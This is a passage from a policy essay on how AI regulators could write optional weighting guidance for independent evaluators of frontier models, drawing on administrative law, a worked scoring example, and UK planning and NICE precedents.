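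*Appalachian Power* is closer to the situation of outside evaluators, because the EPA was addressing state and local authorities that issue air-pollution permits. In 1998 it told them to review whether existing monitoring requirements were good enough and to tighten those that were not. The EPA could block any permit it objected to. Randolph wrote for the D.C. Circuit that guidance is binding in practice if an agency treats it like a rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads others to believe it will reject permits that do not comply.

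The EPA pointed to a closing paragraph stating that its policies were "intended solely as guidance". Randolph dismissed this as boilerplate that the agency had been adding to its guidance since 1991. Almost every state had already complied with the guidance. The court held that the EPA had in effect amended its regulation without following the required procedure.

Guidance that offers a choice may still count as a binding rule. The D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002) concerned guidance on assessing the risk from PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The guidance allowed applicants to calculate the risk in only two ways. The court held that the document was a rule because, on its face, it purported to bind both the applicants and the EPA. An agency that published a strict and a lenient set of weights and told evaluators to pick one would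 face the same problem.

The EPA had more success with its 2018 guidance on ozone and fine particles, which suggested values below which permitting authorities could treat a plant's contribution to pollution as insignificant. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (Wilkins, 2020), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to the guidance. It held that the guidance was not final enough to review, because the authorities remained free not to use the values and had to justify their decisions in the record of each permit. This is probably the best American model for weighting guidance, since the EPA suggested numbers and left outside decision-makers to justify using them. But it weakens accountability, because a court that finds guidance too tentative to review will not examine whether the numbers are sound.

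### Federal policy in 2026, and California's stricter law

Presidents and their officials also limit guidance, and these limits have tightened since early 2025. In the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), the Attorney General told staff that guidance is unlawful if it purports to directly affect private parties' rights and obligations without going through rulemaking. The policy is not entirely consistent, because less than three weeks earlier the department's *Processes and Procedures for Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents* (2025) had taken effect and confirmed the removal of its 2020 limits on using guidance in enforcement. According to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Backdoor rulemaking*, that rule is still in force.

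The Department of Transportation now has one of the more detailed procedures for issuing guidance. Its lawyers review every guidance document, and some documents go out for public comment. If a document recommends conduct that goes beyond existing law, the department must state prominently that the document does not bind the public. Staff must also make a good-faith estimate of its costs, because companies may spend money to follow advice they could legally ignore.

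Guidance can also trigger the Trump administration's "ten-for-one" policy, under which an agency must identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025), written by the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, applies the policy to significant guidance that the office has reviewed and that imposes costs. Guidance can be significant if it raises novel legal or policy issues, and weights for frontier-model evaluators might well do so. Even an instruction to an agency's own field staff can count if it materially affects people outside the government. An agency might obtain an exemption for guidance that mainly benefits national security, but otherwise the policy could take away much of the speed that made guidance attractive.

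It is unclear whether Executive Order 13891, a 2019 order on guidance, is back in force. The regulation blog Notice & Comment lists it among the orders whose revocation President Trump undid on his first day back in office, but Clark refers to it in the past tense. A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Guidance Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), would make agencies state on the first page of guidance that it does not have "the force and effect of law". A committee sent the bill to the full House in March 2026, and it was still pending in September. After *Appalachian Power*, such a notice would help an agency only if the rest of the guidance and the agency's later conduct were consistent with it.

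The California agency that designates IVOs would instead be subject to the state's own Administrative Procedure Act, which is stricter. A state agency may not use a guideline or standard of general application to implement or interpret the law it administers unless the agency has adopted that guideline or standard through formal rulemaking or has an exemption. Lawyers call guidelines and standards that violate this requirement "underground regulations". In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that a labor agency's written enforcement policy was void for this reason.

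The agency could argue that weights are not a standard if evaluators may freely reject them. Unless it has an exemption, though, it would be safer to put the weights through rulemaking and state in the regulation that they are optional. This would take longer, but evaluators would still be free to depart from the weights.

### The British and European tests

British courts mainly ask whether a public authority has kept an open mind. If a statute gives an official discretion, the official may not "fetter" it by following a policy without considering the case at hand. In *British Oxygen v. Board of Trade* (1970), the board could give companies grants for new equipment but had a policy of refusing any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the board refused it a grant for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal.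 Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications might develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided the department was always willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

A precise number is therefore less of a problem in Britain than in the United States. A British regulator could tell its officials to give cyber capability 40 percent of the weight, as long as they would seriously consider an argument for 25 percent. But British courts expect authorities to publish the policies they apply and to follow them unless there is a good reason not to.

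A European Union recommendation is not binding under the treaties, but it can still have legal effects. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a worker in Belgium sought compensation for a condition that was not on the country's list of occupational diseases. He relied on recommendations from the European Commission. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, especially where they helped to interpret national or European law.

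*FBF v. ACPR* (2021) concerned European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks design and sell retail products. The French Banking Federation (FBF) sued after France's banking supervisor, the ACPR, announced that it would comply with them. Under the authority's founding regulation, supervisors and banks must make every effort to comply with its guidelines, and supervisors that do not comply must explain why. The Court of Justice still found the guidelines non-binding. The federation could not ask the EU courts to annul them, but a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid, and the authority had to stay within its powers. Weights from the EU's AI Office could probably be optional and open to legal challenge in the same way, which is better for accountability than the American result in *Sierra Club*.

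### When the addressee is a private evaluator

Agencies have traditionally used policy statements to explain how they and their staff will use the agency's discretion. An agency can order its staff to follow a policy because it employs them, but it can bind a private evaluator only through a law, a contract or a licence condition. A court would therefore have to consider both whether the evaluator is free to use other weights and whether the agency is free to accept the result.

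The evaluator's freedom to depart from guidance depends on the agency's power over it. In *Appalachian Power*, state authorities were formally in charge of permits, but the EPA could block them. An agency that can suspend an IVO has similar leverage. The UK institute has no comparable power over private evaluators, so a court would have more trouble finding its advice binding.

The guidance would also affect developers, although it is not addressed to them. The companies that sued the EPA were in the same position. They faced the cost of extra monitoring and told the court that one smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars. A developer whose model failed because an evaluator had adopted the suggested weights might be more likely to sue than the evaluator.

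The British rule against fettering discretion applies to public authorities, so a private evaluator could generally apply the same weights to every model without breaking it. But an official with a statutory power to block a release could not adopt the evaluator's conclusion without considering the developer's objections. In the EU, the duty to consider recommendations under *Grimaldi* falls on national courts, and the AI Act does not give evaluators the duty banks have to make every effort to follow guidelines. The Commission could write its weights into the contracts of experts it appoints to evaluate a model, but the weights would then bind those experts.

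### One sentence on cyber risk, drafted twice

An American court would probably treat this sentence as binding:

> Evaluators must give cyber capability at least 40 percent of the weight in their overall conclusion, and the agency will reject any report that gives it less.

It would probably not treat this one as binding:

> The agency suggests giving cyber capability about 40 percent of the weight in the overall conclusion, but an evaluator may use a different weight or method. The agency may accept or reject the report whether or not the evaluator follows this suggestion.

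In the first version, "must" obliges evaluators immediately, and "will reject" leaves the agency no discretion over a report that uses 35 percent. A disclaimer at the end of the document would not change either effect. The second version lets evaluators choose another weight or combine their findings without numerical weights. The agency also remains free to reject a careless report that uses 40 percent so, unlike the FDA, it does not bind itself.

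The second version could still become binding through the agency's conduct. If the agency suspended the first three evaluators that used other weights, the rest would conclude that the weights in the guidance were mandatory, and a court might agree.

Neither sentence requires an evaluator to explain a departure. The agency could ask for reasons in its guidance, but if it required them and suspended evaluators that gave none, a court might treat that requirement as a rule even though the weights were optional. To avoid this problem, the agency could adopt the duty to record departures as a binding rule, after public comment, and leave the weights in guidance.

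### The objection that guidance evades the safeguards of rulemaking

Critics argue that agencies use guidance to make law while avoiding the procedures meant to control them. Randolph described a familiar pattern in which Congress passes a broad statute, the agency writes broad regulations, and the agency then fills in the details through memos. This saves the agency time, and it may also hope to escape review by the courts. Schube (2026) adds in *To Restore Separation of Powers, Agency Guidance Must be Reined In* that companies often follow an agency's reading of the law because they fear enforcement, even though it may be wrong.

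In his partial dissent in *Community Nutrition Institute*, Judge Kenneth Starr argued that notice and comment stands in for the hearings, debate and votes that Congress holds when it makes law. It keeps the state from coercing people on the basis of a policy nobody has openly deliberated. This reasoning applies strongly to how risks are weighed against benefits. Deciding how much an unlikely disaster should count against a useful product is partly a value judgment, and a regulator's technical staff have no special authority to make it for everyone else.

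Starr nevertheless thought the FDA should have won. In his view, the safeguards are needed only when a pronouncement has the force of law in later proceedings, and the action level did not. His colleagues disagreed about when the safeguards are needed, but agreed that agencies should be able to issue guidance that is truly non-binding, because it tells the public what an agency intends and helps its officials use their discretion. Without guidance, evaluators would still use weights, but they would choose them privately, without public comment, and some would be choosing them for a client they hoped to keep.

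This reply works only if evaluators are free in practice to depart from the guidance, and research on other agencies suggests that fear can make optional guidance effectively binding. An agency can reduce the problem by inviting comments on its draft weights even when the law does not require it, and by promising in writing not to punish evaluators for reasoned departures. If evaluators still do not dare to depart, the objection is right, and the agency should either put the weights through rulemaking or withdraw them.

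## Choosing the criteria and writing the weights

A regulator writing guidance has to list the criteria, define a scale for each one, decide how much each should count and set any floors. It should then try the result on models that evaluators have already tested. The list and the scales matter as much as the weights, because a careless list or a vague scale can change an evaluator's conclusion even when every weight looks sensible.

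Evaluators score an invented model, Model M, out of 100 on four criteria, with higher scores for safer results. It gets 70 for biology, 40 for cyber, 60 for loss of control and 80 for safeguards. The evaluators measure the first three with the model's protections off. The release mark, the combined score at which an evaluator advises release, is 60.

Equal weights give Model M 62.5, so it passes. Suppose the regulator thinks cyberattacks are the most pressing danger and suggests weights of 0.20 for biology, 0.40 for cyber, 0.25 for loss of control and 0.15 for safeguards. The combined score is then:

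(0.20 × 70) + (0.40 × 40) + (0.25 × 60) + (0.15 × 80) = 57

Model M now fails on the same test results.

### Criteria that do not overlap

If two criteria measure the same thing, that thing counts twice. Suppose the regulator splits cyber into finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and Model M gets 40 on both. With five equally weighted criteria instead of four, its score drops from 62.5 to 58, and it fails. The split has raised cyber's share of the weight from 25 to 40 percent without anyone deciding to raise it.

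Partial overlap is harder to notice. A criterion for working alone over long periods would overlap with the cyber criterion, because a long attack requires both abilities. Drafters can check for overlap between two criteria by asking whether a single change to the model would change both scores. If it would, they should merge the criteria or narrow one of them.

A weighted sum also works poorly for safeguards, because ten more points on one criterion add the same amount to the total whatever the other scores are. A filter that blocks requests for attack code matters a great deal on a model that can break into networks and hardly at all on one that can't, but Model M gets 12 points for its safeguards whether or not it has that ability.

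The regulator could instead ask evaluators to score the risk that remains in each area with safeguards on, and drop safeguards as a separate criterion. That is more logical, but readers would no longer see how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it. If the regulator keeps safeguards separate, as in Model M, it needs another way to limit how much they can offset a dangerous capability.

Averages can also hide a danger. If evaluators added a fifth criterion for manipulating people and Model M scored 90 on it, the model's equally weighted average would be 68, but it would be just as good at cyberattacks as before. The regulator therefore has to reconsider the release mark whenever it adds or removes a criterion.

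### Scales first, then swing weighting

A 40 percent weight for cyber means nothing until someone defines what scores of 0 and 100 represent. For example, a model might score 0 if it can break into a well-defended company network on its own, and 100 if it helps an attacker no more than a search engine does. The weight then expresses how much going from 0 to 100 on that scale matters, compared with going from 0 to 100 on each of the other scales.

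Now suppose the regulator decides that the bottom of the cyber scale is too extreme and moves it up to the old score of 20. Model M's score falls from 40 to 25, because the model is a quarter of the way up the remaining scale. If cyber keeps its weight of 0.40, the combined score drops from 57 to 51, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion of cyber risk has changed. To preserve its original judgment, the regulator would have to give cyber less weight, because the scale now covers a smaller range, and recalculate the release mark.

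Swing weighting is a way of eliciting weights that makes people think about the scales. A regulator could use it with a panel as follows:

1. Panel members imagine a model that scores 0 on everything.
2. Each member picks the criterion they would most like to raise from 0 to 100, and gives that improvement, or "swing", 100 points.
3. They rate the swing on every other criterion against it. A swing that matters half as much gets 50 points.
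4. The regulator averages the answers and divides each average by the total.

If the averages were 100 for cyber, 62.5 for loss of control, 50 for biology and 37.5 for safeguards, they would total 250 and produce the weights in the guidance for Model M.

The swing on cyber may well matter more than the swing on biology if a model gets 0 on the cyber scale for shutting down a power grid and 0 on the biology scale for explaining a published laboratory procedure. A panel asked only which risk is most important might still put biology first, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a network intrusion.

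The panel should then check that it accepts the trade-offs its weights imply. Cyber has twice the weight of biology, so a 20-point gain on biology should make up for a 10-point loss on cyber. Members might accept that trade for a model that scores 80 on cyber but refuse it for one that scores 30. In that case, either the points on the scale are unevenly spaced or cyber needs a minimum score.

Because weights are partly value judgments, the regulator could ask technical experts to define the scales and a broader group, including members of the public, to rate the swings. It should publish the spread of answers as well as the average, since an average of 0.40 could mean that everyone said 0.40 or that half said 0.20 and half said 0.60.

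### A study that used percentage weights

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) offers regulators a working example of percentage weights in frontier AI. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each group, they set the weights according to their own view of what matters for managing risk.

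The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent and described seven points on the scale. A company gets 0 if it does not mention the matter, 50 if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100 if it meets the highest possible standard. Vague promises, such as saying the company "may consider" something, score lower than firm ones. For some criteria, they took the better of two scores instead of averaging them, so a company with weak internal evaluations could still get full marks by using outside evaluators. A regulator could do the same where one measure can replace another.

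Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent, and a company that adopted every best practice found among the 12 companies would have scored 54 percent.

The group scores show how much the results depend on the weights. Companies' scores ranged from 7 to 49 percent on governance but only from 5 to 28 percent on risk analysis, so governance separated them almost twice as much, although both groups had the same weight. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI because it did much better on governance. If governance had less than about 19 percent of the weight and the other groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind but would fall behind it if risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the other groups.

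Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that they assessed whether companies had made commitments, not whether those commitments were good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their best protection against suspicion is that they published the criteria, the weights and the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate.

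### Should the benefits of release count?

None of the criteria for Model M give credit for usefulness. There is a case for adding one that does, because holding back a model can also do harm. For example, hospitals might go without a tool that finds weaknesses in their software before criminals do. An evaluator that counted only risks and set no acceptable level of risk would never advise releasing a model.

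Evaluators specialise in finding dangers, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the developer, which wants to release the model. The people who benefit are often not the people at risk, since a cyberattack can harm someone who has never used AI. Benefits such as faster economic growth are also so open-ended that a generous estimate of them could outweigh almost any danger.

On balance, the regulator should keep general benefits out of the evaluator's score and leave them to the release decision-maker. The release mark already makes some allowance for them, since a regulator that saw no value in releasing models would have no reason to set it at 60 instead of 95. But evaluators can score benefits that reduce the risk under assessment. For example, they can test whether a model helps defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and include the result in the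 cyber score.

Developers may also argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because a competitor already offers something similar. This may be true, but Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, standards could weaken across the industry. The guidance could recommend that evaluators report this argument separately, without changing the scores.

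### Which criteria need a floor

With a cyber floor of 45, Model M fails whatever the weights are, even if cyber has only 1 percent of the weight and the combined score is 68.

The regulator can decide where floors belong by asking its panel members, for each criterion, whether any score is so low that they would refuse release even if the model scored 100 on everything else. They are most likely to say yes where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and suffered by people who did not choose the risk. A good score on another criterion often does nothing to reduce such a harm. For example, Model M's score of 70 for biology does not reduce the risk of a cyberattack on a hospital.

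The main drawback of a floor is that a small difference in scores can decide the outcome. A model that scores 44 fails while one that scores 46 may pass, and the tests may be too imprecise to distinguish them. If Model M's true cyber score could be anywhere from 32 to 48, the guidance has to state whether evaluators should compare the floor with the best estimate of 40 or with one end of the range. Using the lower end is more cautious and gives developers a reason to allow longer tests that narrow the range.

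Floors can also make the weights pointless. If every criterion had a floor of 60, any model that cleared them all would have a combined score of at least 60 under any weights. A regulator that wants both floors and meaningful weights should use floors only for a few unacceptable results and set them well below the release mark.

A floor also needs a definition that evaluators can test. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A floor of "no severe cyber capability" would have the same weakness. "Completes fewer than one in ten attacks on a specified test network" would be easier to apply, although the regulator would have to update the network as models improve.

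### What happens when guidance uses words

England's planning system shows how readers interpret verbal weights. Local councils decide most applications to build, and planning inspectors decide most appeals. Both must take into account the National Planning Policy Framework, which for years asked them to give certain matters "great", "significant" or "substantial" weight. *Reform and strengthen* (Clements and Spry, 2024), a planning consultancy's analysis, lists many of these, including substantial weight for harm to the Green Belt (the protected land around cities), great weight for conserving listed buildings and other heritage, and significant weight for supporting economic growth.

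Readers assumed that "great", "substantial" and "significant" formed a ranking. When the housing ministry, MHCLG, proposed using "substantial" for everything, Historic England, the government's heritage adviser, objected. It explained in *Proposed Reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026) that people regarded "great weight" as the strongest term, so the change could reduce protection for heritage. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought that renewable energy had gained, because its benefits went from "significant" to "substantial" weight. Together, the two readings imply that "great" ranks highest and "significant" lowest.

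In its December 2025 consultation paper, *National Planning Policy Framework* (2025), the ministry (MHCLG) wrote that the terms generally did not imply a hierarchy. It adopted the single word in August 2026. Of the 1,133 people and organisations that answered the question, 62 percent agreed at least partly with the change and 20 percent disagreed, according to MHCLG's *Government response to the proposed reforms to the National Planning Policy Framework* (2026). Some wanted a real hierarchy, but the ministry decided that clarity mattered more and repeated that decision-makers determine the weight in each case.

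Using the same word for every weight removes a misleading ranking but gives decision-makers less help. If harm to a listed building and the benefits of a new business both have substantial weight, a decision-maker still has to judge which matters more. Similarly, if a regulator asked evaluators to give substantial weight to both cyber capability and safeguards, the evaluators would still have to decide whether Model M should pass.

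Planning professionals often disagree about the same proposal. Clements and Spry examined 639 appeals over developments of at least 50 homes, decided between January 2021 and August 2024. Where a council's professional planning officer had refused permission or recommended refusal, the inspector approved the scheme in 46 percent of cases. Clements and Spry think officers and inspectors probably differ over the weights, how well a scheme meets each policy, and the final balance. Developers may also resolve technical problems before an appeal. The figure therefore shows how much room there is for judgment, but not how much of the disagreement comes from the words.

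Clements and Spry warn against confusing weights with scores. In one of their examples, an inspector considered a proposal for four houses in an area with a severe shortage of housing land. He gave the new homes only "moderate weight" because there were few of them, but gave "significant" weight to the effect on the area's appearance, and dismissed the appeal. Clements and Spry object that a small scheme usually does little harm too. The size of a benefit or harm belongs in its score, and decision-makers bias the result if they also use it to adjust the weight on only one side.

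People read verbal probabilities differently, even when the words have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave American volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The volunteers generally gave answers too close to 50 percent, reading "very likely" as less likely than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their answers also varied with their views on climate change.

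Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages. Adding the numerical range next to the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The participants were members of the public reading about probabilities, and evaluators reading about weights might do better. Still, writing "great weight (35 to 45 percent)" takes little effort, and evaluators who work for developers have their own reasons to interpret "great" loosely.

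### Presumptions

A presumption sets a default answer and describes what would overcome it. English planning policy has generally had some form of presumption in favor of development since 1949, and the National Planning Policy Framework introduced a new one in 2012. In the version in force in 2024, if a council's most important policies were out of date, it generally had to approve a scheme unless the harm would "significantly and demonstrably" outweigh the benefits, a test planners call the tilted balance.

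Its record is mixed. Clements and Spry credit the 2012 presumption with helping to raise approvals between 2013 and 2016. But they also cite research on 67 major housing appeals from the first nine months of 2019 in which decision-makers applied the tilted balance. Fewer than one in five of those appeals succeeded.

In December 2024 MHCLG created a new category, the "grey belt", for lower-quality Green Belt land where it would allow building more readily. A year later the ministry reported that 80 percent of major housing appeals on such land had succeeded, and thought the homes would probably not have been built under the old policy. Moving cases into a more favorable category may have more effect than strengthening an adjective. However, developers choose which refusals to appeal, and the ministry did not compare these sites with similar ones outside the category.

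The August 2026 framework relies more on presumptions. *The revised NPPF* (Dehon, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by planning barristers, explains that councils should approve development inside a settlement unless the harm would "substantially" outweigh the benefits. Outside settlements, they should refuse most development that does not fall into a listed category. The barristers expect disputes over where a settlement ends and how to treat a site that straddles the boundary. If an AI regulator wrote a presumption against releasing "models with advanced cyber capability", it would face similar disputes, with evaluators arguing less about weights and more about what "advanced" means.

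The new framework also tells decision-makers to give "no weight" to certain local policies that require extra gains for wildlife. Dehon and colleagues expect a court challenge, because the instruction appears to remove discretion that judges have repeatedly left to decision-makers. For AI evaluators, a suggested weight of zero would be most useful for matters that should never affect a safety conclusion, such as the developer's launch date.

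### NICE's numbers

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which medicines to fund. It has used both a loosely worded extra weight and a precise one. Its committees compare a treatment's cost with the health it adds, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. In 2009 they normally accepted costs of up to £30,000 per QALY.

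NICE's *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009) gave the committees supplementary advice on treatments that cost more than that but might extend life for small groups of patients with incurable illnesses and short life expectancy. Committees considered how much extra weight the added life would need for the treatment to count as good value. In practice they accepted costs of up to about £50,000 per QALY, which amounts to a weight of about 1.7.

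OHE, a health economics research organisation, points out that NICE's policy was based on the assumption that the public wanted extra weight for such patients, although there was little scientific evidence for this. A regulator that set the weights for AI assessments by guessing what the public fears would be open to the same criticism.

In 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life advice with weights based on severity. Its analysts estimate how many QALYs patients lose because of their condition, in total and as a share of what they could otherwise expect. A treatment's benefits get a weight of 1.2 if the loss is at least 12 QALYs or 85 percent, and 1.7 if it is at least 18 QALYs or 95 percent.

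A young patient who could expect 40 QALYs in good health but only 20 with the disease loses 20 QALYs, so the weight is 1.7, even though the patient is nowhere near death. An older patient with advanced cancer might expect 8 QALYs without the disease and 0.8 with it. That patient loses 7.2 QALYs, or 90 percent, so the weight is 1.2. Under the old advice, the cancer treatment could have received about 1.7. The new weights also jump sharply at 18 QALYs, where the weight is 1.7, while a loss of 17.9 may get only 1.2.

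In an account of its review, NICE reports that its committees recommended 84.4 percent of treatments that received a severity weight, compared with 82.7 percent of those that had received the end-of-life weight. For advanced cancer treatments, it reports 80 percent under the new system and 75 percent under the old one. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weights, because the treatments were different and companies can lower their prices to win approval.

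The pharmaceutical industry is less satisfied. Its British trade association, the ABPI, argues in *Understanding medicines access* that NICE has applied the weights more conservatively than necessary, and that some medicines that once qualified for the end-of-life weight can no longer get the highest weight. Companies stand to gain from higher weights, but they could identify what they had lost because NICE published numbers. NICE can also track the average weight its committees apply, which it could not do if it had told them to give severity "great weight".

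The comparison with AI is limited because NICE's committees belong to the organisation that sets the weights and start from a common unit of health. AI evaluators have no equivalent unit for comparing a cyberattack with a loss of control, so their weights would depend much more on how the regulator defined its scales.

### Ranges, worked cases and combinations

Giving a weight as a range shows that the regulator is unsure of the right number. It also lets an evaluator choose the end that suits its client, so the regulator should ask for the combined score at both ends. A worked case describes a model, gives its scores and explains the conclusion. Unlike a list of percentages, it shows evaluators the reasoning and how the criteria interact. But evaluators may treat worked cases as precedents and struggle with a model that resembles none of them.

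The table applies each form to Model M.

| Form | Possible wording | Result for Model M | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Give great weight to cyber capability | Depends on the reader | People disagree about "great" |
| Number | Give cyber 40 percent and use the other suggested weights | Fails with 57 | Looks more exact than the evidence allows |
| Range | Give cyber 30 to 50 percent and keep the other weights in proportion | Fails with between 54.2 and 59.8 | Evaluators can choose the convenient end |
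| Presumption | Advise against release below 50 on cyber unless safeguards clearly make up for it | Fails unless the evaluator thinks safeguards of 80 are enough | Moves the dispute to "clearly" |
| Floor | Advise against release below 45 on cyber | Fails under any weights | A point or two can decide the result |
| Worked case | Explain why a model with these scores should fail | Fails by comparison | Gives little help with unfamiliar models |

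A combination would probably work best. The regulator could suggest a number for each criterion with a range around it, set a minimum for cyber, and add worked examples on both sides of the release threshold. It could also explain in words why cyber counts most, as long as the numbers appeared alongside the explanation.

### Testing the draft on past cases

NICE designed its severity weights to direct about as much extra money to favored treatments as the end-of-life advice had. Its analysts used appraisals from before 2022 to choose the cut-offs and weights. Njoroge, Walton and Hodgson applied the new weights to 138 decisions from 132 appraisals published from 2020 to 2022. Of these decisions, 46 had received the end-of-life weight and 57 would have qualified for a severity weight.

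NICE DSU's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals*, from the academic unit that supports NICE's appraisals, reports that fewer of the 57 topics in the first year qualified for the weights than NICE had expected. In September 2024 the board considered NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), in which staff recommended leaving the weights unchanged, continuing to monitor the average, and doing more research on what the public thinks about severity.

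An AI regulator could collect the scores of models that evaluators have already tested, remove the names, and apply its draft weights. If a model that experts consider dangerous passes, either the weights or the experts' reasons need to be reexamined. The regulator should reserve some models for a final test, because weights adjusted to fit every known case may work badly on new ones.

This test will be weaker than NICE's because far fewer frontier models exist, evaluators have tested them in different ways, and a model that has caused no disaster so far may still have been a bad risk. Matching past decisions also preserves past mistakes. NICE aimed for neutrality and so carried over the overall generosity of a policy that had little evidence behind it.

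The regulator should also find out how far each weight can move before a result changes. If the other weights stay in proportion to one another, Model M passes on its combined score only when cyber has less than about 29 percent of the weight. An evaluator that departed from the guidance and gave cyber 25 percent would get a passing combined score of 61.25, but the model would still be below the cyber floor.

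## Predicting how far evaluators will follow

Model M passes with a combined score of 62.5 under equal weights and fails with 57 under the suggested ones. A real evaluator may settle in between. If it has always given cyber 25 percent of the weight and the guidance suggests 40, it might move to 31. The regulator needs to predict how far evaluators will move, because the suggested weights affect results only if evaluators act on them. It also needs to know whether moving would improve their conclusions, since the suggested weights may be wrong.

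### The adoption rate

The adoption rate (λ) measures how far an evaluator moves from its own weights to the guidance, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully):

weight used = (1 − λ) × own weight + λ × guidance weight

The evaluator that went from 25 to 31 percent covered 6 of the 15 points between its old weight and the suggested one, so its λ is 0.4. If an evaluator starts from equal weights and moves equally far on every criterion, Model M's combined score is:

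score = 62.5 − 5.5λ

The score falls to the release mark of 60 when λ is about 0.45. An evaluator with a λ of 0.4 passes the model with 60.3, and one with a λ of 0.5 fails it with 59.75. (This leaves aside the cyber floor, which Model M would miss at any λ.) λ may make no difference for other models. For example, a model that scores 75 under an evaluator's own weights and 68 under the guidance passes at any λ.

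This arithmetic assumes that the evaluator has definite weights before it reads the guidance, that it combines scores by adding them, and that the guidance does not change the scores. The last assumption is the weakest. An evaluator that adopted the guidance fully but wanted Model M to pass could raise the cyber score from 40 to 47.5, which would bring the total back to 60, and a regulator that checked only the weights would still record full adoption.

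### Scatter and shared error

Guidance makes evaluators more alike. That removes some of their individual mistakes and spreads any mistake the regulator has made.

Suppose cyber has a right weight, and that evaluators' own weights are independent and centred on it, with a standard deviation of σ. The guidance misses the right weight by b. An evaluator that partly adopts the guidance keeps a share (1 − λ) of its own error and takes on a share λ of the regulator's. If a release decision-maker averages the weights of n evaluators, their individual errors partly cancel out. The regulator's error does not, because they have all copied it. The expected squared error of the average is:

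(1 − λ)²σ²/n + λ²b²

The best λ is (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²), where n is the number of evaluators. If σ is 0.10 and b is 0.05, the best λ is 0.8 for one evaluator, 0.5 for four and 0.2 for sixteen. A decision-maker with more independent opinions gains less when evaluators follow the guidance.

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points of weight. In the last column, half the variance in the evaluators' own weights comes from a source they share.

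| λ | One evaluator | Four independent evaluators | Four evaluators with a common source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The last column is probably the most realistic when there are several evaluators, because they read the same research, use similar tests and depend on the same few developers for access. Averaging cannot remove an error they all make, so the best λ rises to 0.71, and it stays above 0.67 however many evaluators join. The "soft pressure" that a METR staff member described to California senators would cause such an error if it led every evaluator to judge its hosts too leniently.

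Guidance helps with an error that the evaluators share only if the regulator does not make the same one. If the evaluators and the regulator all set the cyber weight 5 points too low, the average stays 5 points too low at every λ.

The regulator can estimate σ, but not b, by asking evaluators for their weights. If b is 0.15 instead of 0.05, the best λ for one evaluator falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Full adoption does better than ignoring the guidance only if b is smaller than σ/√n, so a regulator that is no better informed than a typical evaluator should not hope for full adoption. The idea of a right weight is also a simplification, because weights are partly value judgments. One could define it as the weight a well-informed public would choose, but nobody has measured that.

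Averages are also irrelevant when the developer picks its evaluator. If four evaluators' weights follow a normal distribution with the same σ, the lowest cyber weight among them will on average be about 10 points below the right weight. A developer with a model like M would try to hire the evaluator with the lowest weight. At a λ of 0.5, the differences between the four are half as large, so the developer gains half as much by choosing among them. This is a reason to want more adoption than the formula recommends for four evaluators.

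### Why people move only part of the way

Psychologists have measured λ for decades under the name "weight of advice". A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise the first. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the example of someone who first guesses 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. That person moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.38. According to their review of earlier studies, the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3.

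One of those studies, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), explained the pattern as egocentric discounting, in which people give more weight to their own opinion than to someone else's. The paper reported three studies of decision-makers and also proposed that advisers build a reputation, which affects how people use their advice. *Seeking advice*, a later paper on how people sample opinions, calls the underweighting of other people's estimates the most consistent finding in this research, even though averaging the estimates is usually the most successful strategy.

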